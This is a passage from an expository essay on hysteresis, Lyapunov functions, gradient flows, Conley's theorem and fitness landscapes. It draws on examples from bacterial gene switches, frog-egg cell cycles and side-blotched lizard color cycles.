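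Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues, in *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli* (2004), measured the effect cell by cell. They gave the bacteria a gene for a green fluorescent protein under the same control as the *lac* genes, so that cells glowed when those genes were on. They grew one culture overnight with plenty of TMG and another with none, then moved cells from both into fresh media with various amounts of TMG. After 20 hours, they measured about 1,000 cells from each population. It took more than 30 micromolar of TMG to turn on cells that were initially off, and less than 3 micromolar to turn off cells that were initially on. Near these limits the populations were mixed. At 18 micromolar, some of the initially off cells became more than 100 times as bright as the rest. The average brightness of a population would have changed smoothly with the amount of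 TMG, even though individual cells were never between on and off.

Ozbudak and colleagues also used the feedback explanation to predict how to remove the hysteresis. In ordinary cells, the repressor can reduce the activity of the *lac* genes about 170-fold. They calculated that the two states would disappear if this factor fell below nine. To lower the factor, they added small rings of DNA that bound some of the repressor. Cells with a factor of 50 still had two states and a history-dependent response, but in cells with a factor of 5, the brightness rose gradually as TMG increased.

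Chance occasionally switches a cell from one state to the other, just as it can move a particle between the two sides of a double well. Gordon and colleagues took cells that were off and grew them in 6 micromolar TMG, and 0.3 percent of them turned on. Switching on was about 1,000 times as common as mutations with the same effect. When the researchers deleted two genes that help cells correct errors in copying DNA into RNA, switching became 55 times as common. A brief error can thus put a cell and its descendants into the other state. *Heritable Change Caused by Transient Transcription Errors* reports that colonies grown from single cells, some on and some off, kept their states side by side in the same medium.

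The cell's stock of proteins, which it passes on when it divides, carries the history here. *Subpopulations of sensorless bacteria drive fitness in fluctuating environments* compares the estimated number of lactose-digesting enzyme molecules that individual cells inherited with how long those cells took to turn on in lactose. We can therefore add this hidden variable to the state, but measuring it requires following single cells under a microscope, whereas anyone who mixes the medium knows how much sugar it contains.

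"The cell seeks food" doesn't predict this behavior, because a cell that seeks food has no reason to make proteins for TMG, a molecule it cannot eat. Biologists once called the phenomenon "enzymatic adaptation", which suggests otherwise. According to *Diauxic Inhibition*, a history of Jacques Monod's research, Monod, Melvin Cohn and others replaced the term with "enzymatic induction" in 1953 because "adaptation" already had a broader meaning in biology. *Induced enzyme synthesis* calls the old name a "teleological disguise", since making the enzyme doesn't necessarily make the cell any fitter, as the TMG case shows.

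If the cell responds to TMG as if it were lactose, that would explain why the genes turn on at high concentrations and off at low ones, but not why the two thresholds differ tenfold. The best defense of the optimizer view is that switching can itself do harm. A thermostat that starts a furnace at 19 degrees and stops it at 21 has hysteresis by design, because starting and stopping every few seconds would wear the furnace out, and "it keeps the room near 20 degrees" still predicts its behavior very well. *Is Transcriptional Regulation of Metabolic Pathways an Optimal Strategy for Fitness?* makes a similar case for cells. Switching can slow growth for a while, so a cell's best strategy in a changing environment may include hysteresis.

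The defense is sound as a general point, so hysteresis alone cannot show that a system lacks a goal. It is less convincing for the *lac* switch. *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli on lactose* (2007) reports that neither early nor later studies found two stable states during growth on lactose alone. With lactose and glucose mixed, the early studies found two states but the later ones did not. If hysteresis were a feeding strategy, one would expect to see it when the cells grow on lactose. The feedback model, by contrast, predicted how altered cells would respond before anyone had made them.

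### Frog eggs

A dividing cell copies its chromosomes and then separates the copies in a phase called mitosis. It must finish copying before mitosis and not slip back halfway through. *The bistable mitotic switch in fission yeast* explains that strict alternation between copying and separation keeps the number of chromosomes constant from one generation to the next. The enzyme that drives a cell into mitosis, Cdc2 or Cdk1, works only when bound to another protein, cyclin. The active enzyme turns on a protein that activates it and turns off one that inhibits it, so there is positive feedback here too.

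In 1993 Bela Novak and John Tyson predicted from a mathematical model that it takes more cyclin to start mitosis than to sustain it. In a rival model by Albert Goldbeter, the threshold was the same for both, and the cycle came from a delay in destroying cyclin. Earlier experiments fitted either model, because nobody had measured both thresholds in the same mitosis.

Sha, Moore and colleagues, in *Hysteresis drives cell-cycle transitions in Xenopus laevis egg extracts* (2003), studied the cell cycle in the contents of crushed frog eggs, which go through the cycle without intact cells. They added sperm nuclei so that they could see the phase under a microscope. To control the amount of cyclin, they used a drug to stop the extract from making its own and added fixed amounts of a cyclin that the extract could not destroy. Extracts that had not begun mitosis entered it at 40 nanomolar of cyclin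 but not at 32. Extracts already in mitosis stayed there at 24 nanomolar but left it at 16. At 24 and 32 nanomolar, the extract could remain in either phase, depending on where it started.

The researchers had applied the drug at different times in the two tests, so extracts already in mitosis might have made some other relevant protein. When they repeated the test with the drug applied at the same time in both, the threshold for leaving mitosis was still two to three times lower than for entering. Also in 2003, Joseph Pomerening and colleagues found thresholds of about 70 nanomolar for entering and 40 for leaving, according to Stanford University's *Bistable Switches and Cell Cycle Oscillations*. The gap matters more than the absolute numbers because batches of cyclin differ in strength, and one of Sha's activated the enzyme at 19 nanomolar.

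The double-well picture also predicts that the system will move slowly when h is just past the threshold. At h = 0.395, the slope where the left hollow used to be is only 0.01, so the system creeps through that region before it falls. Sha and colleagues saw this slowing in the extracts. Mitosis began 60 minutes after they added the cyclin at 40 nanomolar, 45 minutes at 50 nanomolar, and 30 minutes at 60 or above.

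The description "it seeks to divide its chromosomes correctly" works better here than "it seeks food" did for the bacteria. It suggests that mitosis should not reverse midway and that uncopied DNA should delay its start. As this suggests, when Sha and colleagues blocked copying, the amount of cyclin needed to start mitosis rose from 40 nanomolar to between 80 and 100. But at 100 nanomolar the extract entered mitosis with its DNA uncopied. And when the cyclin was indestructible and plentiful, extracts that should have finished mitosis stayed in it. The objective predicts behavior in roughly the conditions in which frogs evolved, while the feedback model also covers the conditions that the experimenters invented. Even in the frog, according to Stanford University, embryos need the switch for their first division cycle after fertilization but not for cycles 2 to 12.

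In these tests the experimenters controlled the amount of cyclin. Without that control, an extract makes cyclin until the level passes the upper threshold and mitosis begins. The active enzyme then triggers cyclin's destruction until the level falls below the lower threshold, and the cycle starts again. In this case cyclin is part of the state instead of an input, and the state moves around the hysteresis loop without coming to rest.

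## Can a system that goes round still be going downhill?

A frog extract that keeps cycling returns to the same levels of cyclin and active enzyme, so no quantity that depends only on those levels can fall the whole time. But a system can also go round without returning to the same state. A damped weight on a spring swings through smaller and smaller cycles, and its energy falls even though its flow fails the loop test for a potential.

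The simplest example is a spiral in the plane. Suppose x changes at the rate −x − wy and y changes at the rate wx − y, where w is a fixed number. If w is 0, this is the ball in honey. Otherwise the system circles the center as it approaches. Its distance from the center shrinks in proportion to e^(−t), while its direction turns through w radians per unit of time. When w is 10, a full turn takes 0.63 units of time and leaves the system at 53 percent of its previous distance.

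This flow is the inward flow (−x, −y) plus w times the circulating flow (−y, x), so its total around the circle of radius 1 is 2πw. The spiral therefore fails the loop test for every w except 0. But x² + y², the squared distance from the center, changes at the rate 2x(−x − wy) + 2y(wx − y), which equals −2(x² + y²) because the terms containing w cancel. The squared distance is therefore a strict Lyapunov function for every w, meaning that it falls everywhere except at rest points.

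### Splitting the flow in two

The spiral can be split into a part that descends and a part that circulates. *The Helmholtz-Hodge Decomposition* (2013), a survey by Bhatia, Norgard and colleagues, traces this method from Helmholtz's 1858 work on fluid motion through its many later versions. The *Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition* writes a flow as the downhill slope of a potential V plus a *rotational component*, which has no divergence, meaning that as much flows into any small region as out of it. For the spiral, one split has V = (x² + y²)/2, the bowl from before, and the rotational component w(−y, x).

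Other splits of the same spiral are equally valid. The remainder has no divergence as long as the second derivatives of V in the x and y directions add up to 2. The bowl meets this condition, but so do the trough x² and the saddle 2x² − y², which has no lowest point. *Construction of Lyapunov functions using Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition* (Suda, 2019) gives the general rule that one can add to V any harmonic function, meaning one whose second derivatives in x and y add up to zero, and adjust the remainder to compensate.

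*Quasi-potential landscape in complex multi-stable systems* (2012) notes that V also doesn't have to fall as the system moves. For example, in the trough V = x² with w = 1, x is increasing at a rate of 1 at the point (1, −2), so the system is climbing the side of the trough.

The usual way to get a single answer is to choose a region and require that the rotational component never cross its edge. On a disc around the center, this condition gives the bowl, because w(−y, x) runs along circles. But suppose the region is an ellipse extending 2 units from the center in the x direction and 1 unit in the y direction. The rotational component must now run along the ellipse, so it becomes w(−1.6y, 0.4x), and the potential becomes (x² + y²)/2 − 0.6wxy. When w is 10, this is a saddle that slopes down from the center along the line x = y. The choice of region has changed the potential, although the system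 moves exactly as before. In practice, the usual conditions at the edge may also be incompatible with a flow that continues past the edge of the data, as Bhatia, Pascucci and Bremer (2014) note in *The Natural Helmholtz-Hodge Decomposition for Open-Boundary Flow Analysis*.

Suda shows that a careful choice of split can make V useful. If the flow has negative divergence at a rest point, some split has a potential with its minimum there. Under a further condition, the potential also falls along every motion nearby. The bowl meets a stronger condition, that its slope is at right angles to the rotational component everywhere. Suda proves that under this condition, any motion that stays in a bounded region approaches the places where V is level. But we recognize a good split by checking whether V falls, so V is useful because it is a Lyapunov function.

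The loop test also depends on the choice of metric, because the metric determines how far a flow points along a path. Let V = (x² + xy + y²)/2, and let a step in the y direction count as twice as long as usual. Steepest descent then gives the flow (−x − y/2, −x/8 − y/4). With ordinary distances, the loop test around the unit circle gives a total of 3π/8 instead of 0, although this is a gradient flow by construction. Failing the loop test rules out a gradient flow only in the metric used for the test, so the spiral might still be a gradient flow in another metric.

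### State spaces with holes

The loop test can also mislead if one checks only small loops. Cantarella, DeTurck and Gluck, in *Vector Calculus and the Topology of Domains in 3-Space*, give the example of the magnetic field around a long straight wire. The field circles the wire, and its strength at distance r is 1/r. In a doughnut-shaped region with the wire running through its hole, every small loop gives a total of 0, so the field looks like a slope in any small region. But a circle of radius r around the wire has length 2πr, and the field's strength along it is 1/r, so the total is 2π whatever the radius, and the field has no potential on the whole doughnut.

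In a region without a hole, one can fill any loop with small loops whose totals add up to the total for the large one. A loop around a hole can't be filled this way, so one has to test a loop around each hole as well as the small ones. The decomposition also needs a third part for flows like this one, which have no divergence and pass every small test. Cantarella and colleagues prove that the number of independent flows of this kind that run along the region's surface equals the number of holes through the region.

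A state space has a hole of this sort whenever one of its variables is an angle. A flow with one variable always has a potential if the variable lies on a line, but the position of a clock hand lies on a circle. A hand that moves steadily clockwise returns to twelve after every turn, so its flow has no potential.

### A matrix times a slope

One can also turn the slope itself instead of adding a rotational component to it. A matrix is a table of numbers that converts one arrow into another, usually by turning and stretching it. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux announce a theorem in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* that covers every flow with a conserved or falling quantity V, provided that V is smooth and has no unusually flat rest points. Under this theorem, the flow equals a matrix times the slope of V wherever that slope is not zero, and the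 matrix may vary from place to place.

If V is conserved, the matrix can be antisymmetric, meaning it always produces an arrow at right angles to the slope. If V falls wherever the system moves, the matrix can be negative definite, meaning the arrow is always less than 90 degrees from straight downhill. For the spiral and the bowl, the matrix has rows (−1, −w) and (w, −1). The −1 entries lower V, and the w entries turn the system without changing V.

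A particle with friction also fits this form. Suppose it has mass 1, position x and velocity v, and moves in a potential U with friction of strength c. Its energy is v²/2 + U(x), and the slope of the energy has two components, U′ in the x direction and v in the v direction. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, −c) turns this slope into the equations of motion:

- x′ = v
- v′ = −U′ − cv

The entry −c makes the particle lose energy at the rate cv². If that entry were zero, the matrix would be antisymmetric and the energy would stay constant.

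Energy falls at the rate cv², which is zero whenever the particle is momentarily still, as at the end of each swing, so energy is not a strict Lyapunov function. A small correction can fix this. For a weight on a spring with mass, stiffness and friction all equal to 1, adding half of position times velocity to the energy gives V = (x² + xv + v²)/2. This V falls at a rate equal to V itself, so it keeps falling even at the end of each swing.

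Conversely, any flow of this form has a V that is conserved or falls. So writing a flow as a matrix times a slope gives us exactly the same information as knowing that V never rises. It doesn't help us find V, for which McLachlan and colleagues say "there is no universal method". Their formula for the matrix contains the flow, so we can't use it to predict an unknown flow. They wanted the matrix form for computer simulations. Simulating a system in small time steps can make a conserved energy drift, and the matrix form leads to a method that keeps V constant or falling at every step.

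### Changing the metric until the spiral is steepest

The spiral may be a gradient flow even though the straight path to the center looks steeper, because steepness depends on the metric, which can differ from point to point.

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, use this freedom to prove that any rule that steadily lowers a loss is steepest descent in some metric. A loss is a number that measures how badly a system performs a task, and here it plays the part of V. Let g be the step that the rule takes, and let d be the downhill slope of the loss. Because the loss falls, the dot product of g and d is positive. The construction defines the squared length of any step s as the sum of two terms:

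- (s·d)²/(g·d), which depends on how much s lowers the loss
- a positive multiple of the squared length of the part of s at right angles to g, which penalizes every direction except that of g

Take the spiral with w = 1 at the point (1, 0). The flow there is (−1, 1), and straight downhill is (−1, 0). Both steps lower V at the same rate, because moving in the y direction from (1, 0) doesn't change V to a first approximation, so the shorter step is the steeper one. In ordinary distance, the step along the spiral has length 1.41 and the straight step has length 1, so the straight step is steeper. In the new metric with the multiple set to 1, a step (a, b) has squared length 1.5a² + ab + 0.5b². The step along the spiral then has length 1 and the straight step has length 1.22, so the step along the spiral is steeper, and no other direction is steeper than it.

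The metric has to distort distances to achieve this, and Shoji and colleagues measure the distortion by the *condition number*, which is the largest squared length that the metric gives to a step of ordinary length 1, divided by the smallest. They prove that the least possible condition number is (1 + |sin a|)/(1 − |sin a|), where a is the angle between the system's step and ordinary steepest descent. For the spiral, the tangent of a is w. When w is 1, the condition number is about 5.8, so the metric makes some steps about 2.4 times as long as others of the same ordinary length. When w is 10, the condition number is about 402 and the ratio of lengths is about 20.

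The distortion can also grow without limit along a single path. McLachlan and colleagues give an example in which x changes at the rate −y − x³ and y at the rate x − y³. The squared distance from the center always falls here too, but near the center the cubes are tiny, so the system mostly circles. The condition number is again 5.8 at (1, 0), but it rises to about 40,000 at (0.1, 0). If the step were at right angles to the slope, the loss would not fall, and the construction would require dividing by zero.

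Shoji and colleagues extend the result to rules under which the loss sometimes rises. If the loss is always lower at the end of any time window of a fixed length than at the start, its average over a moving window of that length falls steadily and can serve as V. The result also covers rules that act in separate steps, as long as the steps are small enough. They take this as support for the idea that "the gradient is fundamental to all learning processes".

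The construction does not justify so strong a conclusion. Like the matrix form, it works for every quantity that falls, so calling a rule steepest descent in some metric adds nothing to the statement that the loss falls. As Shoji and colleagues acknowledge, others had already proved the result for continuous motion. *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, 2012) contains one of the earlier proofs. The claim has more content if the metric is fixed in advance, or at least kept simple. The condition number is useful for this because it measures how far a rule is from ordinary steepest descent.

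### The trouble at the rest point

This treatment also fails at one point of the spiral, its center. The metric at (0, 1) is the metric at (1, 0) rotated by 90 degrees, and the same holds for (0, 0.001) and (0.001, 0), because the spiral looks the same at every scale. The metric therefore approaches different limits from different sides of the center, and no single metric there can match them all.

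Bárta proves in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that no metric continuous at the rest point makes a spiral a gradient flow, whatever twice-differentiable Lyapunov function V one uses. Very close to the rest point, the flow is nearly linear and can be described by a matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues give the rates at which small displacements grow or shrink, and a pair of complex eigenvalues means that displacements also rotate. In a gradient flow, the matrix is the product of two symmetric matrices, one from the metric and one from the curvature of V. The product has only real eigenvalues because the metric's matrix is positive definite. The spiral's eigenvalues are −1 ± iw, which are not real unless w is 0.

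*Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional* (Brooks and Maas, 2022) gives the exact conditions for a smooth metric to exist when V has a single rest point at its minimum. V must fall everywhere else, the flow must stop at that point, and the flow's matrix there must satisfy a symmetry condition involving the curvature of V. Some mild smoothness assumptions also apply. The spiral meets all of these requirements except the symmetry condition.

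A damped spring with mass and stiffness equal to 1 has real eigenvalues if the friction c is above 2 and complex eigenvalues if c is below 2. With strong friction, its motion through position and velocity is exactly a gradient flow in a metric that is the same at every point. With weak friction, the weight keeps overshooting its rest point, and no metric that is continuous at that point makes the motion a gradient flow. Every spiral has such a metric if its center is excluded, but repeated overshooting on the way to rest is still evidence against a gradient flow in any reasonable metric.

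### Systems that return

Suppose the system's distance r from the center changes at the rate r(1 − r²), while its direction from the center turns at 1 radian per unit of time. The system moves outward when r is between 0 and 1, and inward when r is greater than 1. From every starting point except the center, it approaches the circle of radius 1 as it goes round, completing a turn every 2π units of time. This circle is a *limit cycle*, a closed loop that nearby motions approach.

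Like the flow (−y, x), this is not a gradient flow under any metric, because a system that leaves a state and returns exactly to it has no strict Lyapunov function.

The quantity V = (1 − r²)²/4 captures part of the motion. It falls at the rate r²(1 − r²)² everywhere except at the center and on the circle, where it is constant. Its graph is a circular moat with a hill in the middle. V predicts that the system will end up in the moat, but not which way it will go round or how fast. *Geometric decomposition of planar vector fields with a limit cycle* (2024) points out that the flow need not vanish where the slope does. On the circle, the slope is zero and the speed is 1, so no matrix can turn the slope into the velocity. Just inside the circle, at r = 0.99, a matrix that makes the motion steepest descent must have a condition number of at least about 10,000.

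The Helmholtz-Hodge split works better than the matrix form here. It writes the flow as the downhill slope of V plus the rotational component (−y, x). The slope determines how quickly the system returns to the circle after a push, and the rotational component determines how long a cycle takes. *Quasi-potential landscape in complex multi-stable systems* recommends the split for studying return speed and cycle time separately. Doubling the rotational component would halve the period without changing the return speed.

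A limit cycle passes Flint's test for an optimizing system if the target is the whole cycle. The system reaches the cycle from a much larger set of states and returns to it after a push. But the push can leave the system permanently ahead of or behind where it would have been on the cycle. So a system can reliably converge on a pattern of behavior without settling into a lowest state.

### Conley's theorem

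Charles Conley proved in 1978 that every continuous flow on a compact space divides into a part that recurs and a part that runs downhill. "Compact" means roughly that the space is bounded and includes its edges, so the system cannot escape. The result later became known as the fundamental theorem of dynamical systems. *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Lewis, 2025) collects its many extensions and corrects errors in some of them.

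Conley called a state *chain recurrent* if the system can return to it with the help of nudges, however small the nudges must be and however long the system must run between them. States on a limit cycle need no nudges. To see why Conley allowed them, imagine a clock hand that slows as it approaches twelve and never reaches it, but starts another turn if pushed past. Left alone, the hand never returns to a position it has left. Yet it has no strict Lyapunov function, because the function's value would have to fall all the way from just after twelve round to just before twelve, and yet be almost equal at those two positions because they are so close together. One tiny nudge per turn keeps the hand going round, so every position is chain recurrent.

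By Conley's theorem, there is always a *complete Lyapunov function*, which stays constant on each recurrent piece, has a different value on each, and falls strictly everywhere else. For the limit cycle, confined to a disc of radius 2, the recurrent pieces are the center and the circle, and the moat-shaped V is a complete Lyapunov function up to a change of scale. In the double well, the recurrent pieces are the two resting states and the top of the hump. For a frictionless spring, every state recurs. Small nudges can also move the spring from one cycle to the next, so all the states form a single piece, and the complete Lyapunov function is constant and gives no information about the motion.

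Even where the function falls, we may learn little from it. *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* (Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr, 2022) shows that, for differential equations, we can choose how fast the function falls throughout any compact set outside the recurrent part. We could make it fall by exactly 1 per unit of time. For the spiral, the logarithm of the distance from the center does this away from the center. Such a function essentially counts down time. It shows that the system does not come back, but it gives us no reason to think that the system has a goal, and we may have to work out the motion before we can write the function down.

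Conley's theorem therefore implies that descent in the weakest sense can fail only in the recurrent part of a system, which may be anything from a few rest points to the whole system. Lewis warns that motion within the recurrent part can be extremely complicated, and the complete Lyapunov function gives no information about that motion.

### Adding noise

When a system is randomly jostled, the useful test is whether it tends to go round in one direction. Whether it returns to an earlier state is a poor test, because even a jostled particle in a bowl will sooner or later revisit almost every neighborhood. A system satisfies *detailed balance* if, in the long run, every transition is as frequent as its reverse. A system without detailed balance can settle into a steady state in which the proportion of time it spends in each condition stays constant while a current keeps circulating.

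Suppose a system has three states, A, B and C. It jumps from A to B, from B to C and from C to A at a rate of 2 per second each, and makes each reverse jump at a rate of 1 per second. By symmetry, it spends a third of its time in each state. It therefore averages 2/3 of a jump per second from A to B and 1/3 of a jump per second from B to A, which gives a net current of 1/3 of a lap per second.

We can detect this current from the rates alone. Under detailed balance, the time spent in A multiplied by the rate from A to B equals the time spent in B multiplied by the rate from B to A. If we write this equation for each pair of states and multiply the three equations together, the times cancel, so the product of the rates around the loop must be the same in both directions. Here the products are 8 and 1, so detailed balance fails.

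This is the loop test again. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the logarithm of a forward rate divided by its reverse acts as the drop in height between two states. If the states had consistent heights, the drops would add up to zero around the loop, but here they add up to log 8. If we change the rate from C to A to 1 and the rate from A to C to 4, both products become 4 and the current falls to zero. The system then spends 1/7 of its time in A, 2/7 in B and 4/7 in C, as if C were the lowest of three hollows.

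Even the version with a current goes downhill in another sense. We can follow the probabilities of A, B and C, which change smoothly, instead of following one system. Brooks and Maas note that the *relative entropy*, which measures how far the present probabilities are from their long-run values, always falls as they change. This holds with or without detailed balance, provided that every state can be reached from every other. The relative entropy is the sum, over the states, of the present probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the long-run probability.

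The probabilities can go downhill without taking the steepest way down. *Trajectorial dissipation and gradient flow for the relative entropy in Markov chains* (2020) presents Jan Maas and Alexander Mielke's theorem that under detailed balance the probabilities follow the gradient of relative entropy in a suitable metric. Dietert, in *Characterisation of gradient flows on finite state Markov chains* (2014), proved that detailed balance is also necessary. Without it, the probabilities can follow the gradient of some other quantity only if the chain's table of rates has no complex eigenvalues. The three-state example with a current has complex eigenvalues, −4.5 ± 0.87i. Its probabilities spiral toward one third each, and the center of the spiral rules out a gradient for the same reason as before. The turning would be hard to see because the probabilities become almost equal long before they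 complete a turn.

The current is just as easy to miss in the steady state. If every jump in the example had a rate of 1.5, the system would still spend a third of its time in each state, but nothing would circulate. Similarly, if noise of equal strength in every direction is added to the spiral in the plane, a snapshot of many copies of the system shows the same round cloud for every w, and a landscape drawn from that cloud is always a bowl. To find the current, an observer has to follow individual systems over time and compare how often they move each way around a loop, as biologists have done in cells and brains.

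## Which living systems climb no landscape?

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a hilly *fitness landscape*. In one version, each point is a possible genetic makeup of a population, and its height is the population's mean fitness, which is roughly the average number of surviving offspring its members leave. Natural selection makes better reproducers more common, and in some models this moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak. In others, the population's genetic makeup cycles or its mean fitness falls.

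### When selection climbs

The usual starting point is the *replicator equation*, which Harper (2009) writes as xᵢ′ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory*. Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is its fitness and f̄ is the mean fitness. A type's share grows if its fitness is above the mean and shrinks if it is below. Fitness often depends on which other types are present. If aᵢⱼ is the payoff to type i from meeting type j, then fᵢ is the average of these payoffs, weighted by the share of each type j.

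Suppose a gene has two versions, or *alleles*. Individuals with one copy of each have fitness 2, and individuals with two copies of the same allele have fitness 1. The payoffs are symmetric, so aᵢⱼ equals aⱼᵢ, because two alleles that meet are in the same individual and share its fitness. If 80 percent of the copies are allele 1, its fitness is 1.2, allele 2's is 1.8, and the mean is 1.32. Allele 1 therefore becomes less common, and mean fitness rises until the two alleles are equally common and the mean is 1.5.

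With symmetric payoffs, mean fitness always rises unless the population is at rest, and *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017) adds that it rises at the greatest possible rate. The greatest possible rate depends on the metric, in this case one that the mathematician Siavash Shahshahani introduced. The squared length of a step is the sum, over all types, of the squared change in share divided by the share itself. A change of one percentage point therefore contributes 50 times as much for a type that makes up 1 percent of the population as for one that makes up 50 percent. This suits copying, because a rare type has few members to copy. In the Shahshahani metric, the replicator equation is a gradient flow whose potential is minus half the mean fitness.

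Shoji and colleagues had to construct a new metric from each flow to make that flow steepest descent. Shahshahani's metric does not depend on the payoffs, so the finding that selection follows the steepest path under it is informative. But this result requires symmetric payoffs, and payoffs between whole organisms often aren't.

### Fitness that depends on company

Suppose cooperators get 3 from each other and 0 from cheats, while cheats get 5 from cooperators and 1 from each other. Cheats are fitter than cooperators in any mixture, so they take over. As they do, the population moves continuously down the fitness landscape, with mean fitness falling from nearly 3 to 1. The population still has a potential, because every one-variable flow on a line has one, but that potential isn't mean fitness.

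With three types there may be no potential at all. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Because the game is zero-sum, mean fitness is always 0 and the landscape is flat. The equations are:

- rock′ = rock × (scissors − paper)
- paper′ = paper × (rock − scissors)
- scissors′ = scissors × (paper − rock)

If we divide each equation by the share on its left, we get the growth rates of the three shares, which add up to zero. The product of the shares therefore never changes. A population that starts with 60 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 20 percent scissors has a product of 0.024. At first paper grows and scissors shrinks. Later paper reaches 60 percent, with the others at 20 percent each, then scissors does the same, and then the population returns to its starting shares.

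Like the frictionless spring, the population returns exactly to its earlier states, so it is not a gradient flow in any metric. A push, such as the arrival of a few extra rocks, permanently moves it to a different cycle.

The cycle repeats exactly only if wins add as much to fitness as losses subtract. If wins add more, the population spirals in toward equal shares, and if they add less, it spirals outward until at any given time one type makes up almost all of it. For the inward spiral, Harper's results give a Lyapunov function, the relative entropy between the resting mix and the present one. So we can't tell whether the population has a function to descend just from knowing that rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

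### What Fisher's theorem claims

Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" (1930) equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Variance is never negative, so the theorem seems to guarantee that populations climb. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) presents the theorem for a single gene, where it is correct that mean fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance.

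In 1972 George Price argued that Fisher meant his theorem to cover only part of the change in mean fitness, and many population geneticists now agree. Mean fitness can change because selection alters how common each gene is, or because the effect of having a given gene changes. On Price's reading, only the first kind of change, with the effects held fixed, equals the variance in fitness due to the genes' separate effects. Fisher attributed the rest to a changing environment, which for any one gene includes the other members of the population.

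Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. At 60 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 20 percent scissors, rock has fitness 0, paper has 0.4 and scissors has −0.4. The variance in fitness is 0.064, so selection alone would raise mean fitness at that rate. But paper is spreading and scissors is declining, so rock players meet more paper and fewer scissors, and their fitness falls. Paper and scissors players gain from the same shift, but rock players are the majority, so the net effect is to lower mean fitness at exactly the rate selection raises it. Price's version of the theorem holds at every moment, but mean fitness does not change.

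### Genes in combination

Mean fitness can fall even if no organism's fitness depends on the others. Consider an organism with one copy of each of two genes, where the first is A or a and the second is B or b. The combinations AB and ab have fitness 1, while Ab and aB have fitness 0.5. In a population that is half AB and half ab, mean fitness is 1. If mating is random, half of all matings pair AB with ab. If offspring inherit the two genes independently, half the offspring of those matings are Ab or aB. These make up a quarter of the next generation, so mean fitness drops to 0.875.

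The cause is *recombination*, the reshuffling of genes between parents. Selection played no part in that generation because everyone had the same fitness. The alleles A, a, B and b are exactly as common after the drop as before it, so a map of allele frequencies alone cannot give mean fitness a definite height. P. A. P. Moran proved both points for the standard two-gene model in 1964. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists them along with a third, that the population's resting states generally aren't at the peaks or other level places of mean fitness.

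Selection and recombination can also keep a population moving forever. In *Cycling in Simple Genetic Systems*, Akin (1982) describes stable limit cycles in a model with two genes, each with two alleles, even though every genotype has a fixed fitness. A year earlier, Alan Hastings had found lasting cycles in a version with separate generations. In *Gradients versus Cycling in Genetic Selection Models*, Hofbauer sorts many such models and finds that the simplest are gradient systems in a suitable metric, while more complicated ones may cycle.

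How much this matters for real populations depends on the strength of selection. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in the two-locus two-allele model with weak selection*, if selection is weak enough compared with recombination, every population in the model settles to an equilibrium, apart from degenerate cases. In the limit of very weak selection, mean fitness always rises, as in Wright's picture. Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2023), in *Selection-recombination-mutation dynamics*, find that once mutation is added, weak selection still gives gradient-like behavior if the two genes mutate independently, but can give lasting oscillations if they don't. Wright's landscape thus approximates slow evolution well at genes that are inherited nearly independently, but not strong selection on genes that tend to be inherited together.

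### Lizards

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue males guard smaller territories, and yellow males hold none but sneak onto other males' territories. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively followed the males on a 250-meter sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) reproduces part of their 1996 report.

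Researchers marked between 62 and 127 male lizards a year from 1991 on, mapped where each one lived and counted the females within its range. When several males could reach the same female, the researchers credited each with a share of her. In 1992, a blue male lost sole access to 0.11 females for every orange neighbor. A yellow male gained sole access to 0.23 females and shared access equivalent to another 0.54 for every orange neighbor. Blue males gained 0.25 shared females for every yellow neighbor. Blue was common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

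That is only one turn of the cycle, and a population spiraling inward while the weather disturbed it could produce the same record. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) fitted a replicator equation to about 25 years of counts from the original outcrop and 14 years from three others, which they had stocked with different mixtures of colors. The best reply to each color was the one rock-paper-scissors predicts, but each color did worst against itself, which makes the mixture much more stable. In a constant climate, the fitted population would spiral into a mix of 38 percent orange, 40 percent blue and 22 percent yellow in at most five to eight years, even from a lopsided start.

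In their account, hot summers and crowding shift the resting mix from year to year, so the population keeps moving toward "an erratic moving target". This also explains why all four populations synchronized within ten generations. The outcrops share their weather, but nothing would have synchronized independent cycles. If the fit is right, the standard example of evolution going in circles is closer to a damped spring that is repeatedly shaken. In a constant climate, the system would have a Lyapunov function, at least near the resting mix.

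The fit wrongly assumed that three alleles of one gene produce the three colors. Biologists could not test this by breeding side-blotched lizards, because the males don't develop their colors in captivity (The New York Times, 2026). *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the DNA of wild males. All 44 orange males had two copies of one variant near a gene that helps make pigments and brain chemicals, and 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of another variant. Yellow males were genetically like blue ones. Corl and colleagues think that males with the blue variant turn yellow if they fail to win a territory. This would predict that the frequencies of blue and yellow males rise and fall together, as they did across 14 years of surveys.

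The mixture is easier to maintain under the new genetic model. In simulated populations of 100, the old three-allele model lost an allele in 91 percent of trials, while the new model did so in 3 percent if 40 percent of the males with the blue variant became yellow. One version of the new model also cycles every six generations, much closer to the observed five years than the old model's 44 generations. It is therefore unclear again how much of the lizards' cycle comes from the game and how much from the weather.

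### Toxic bacteria

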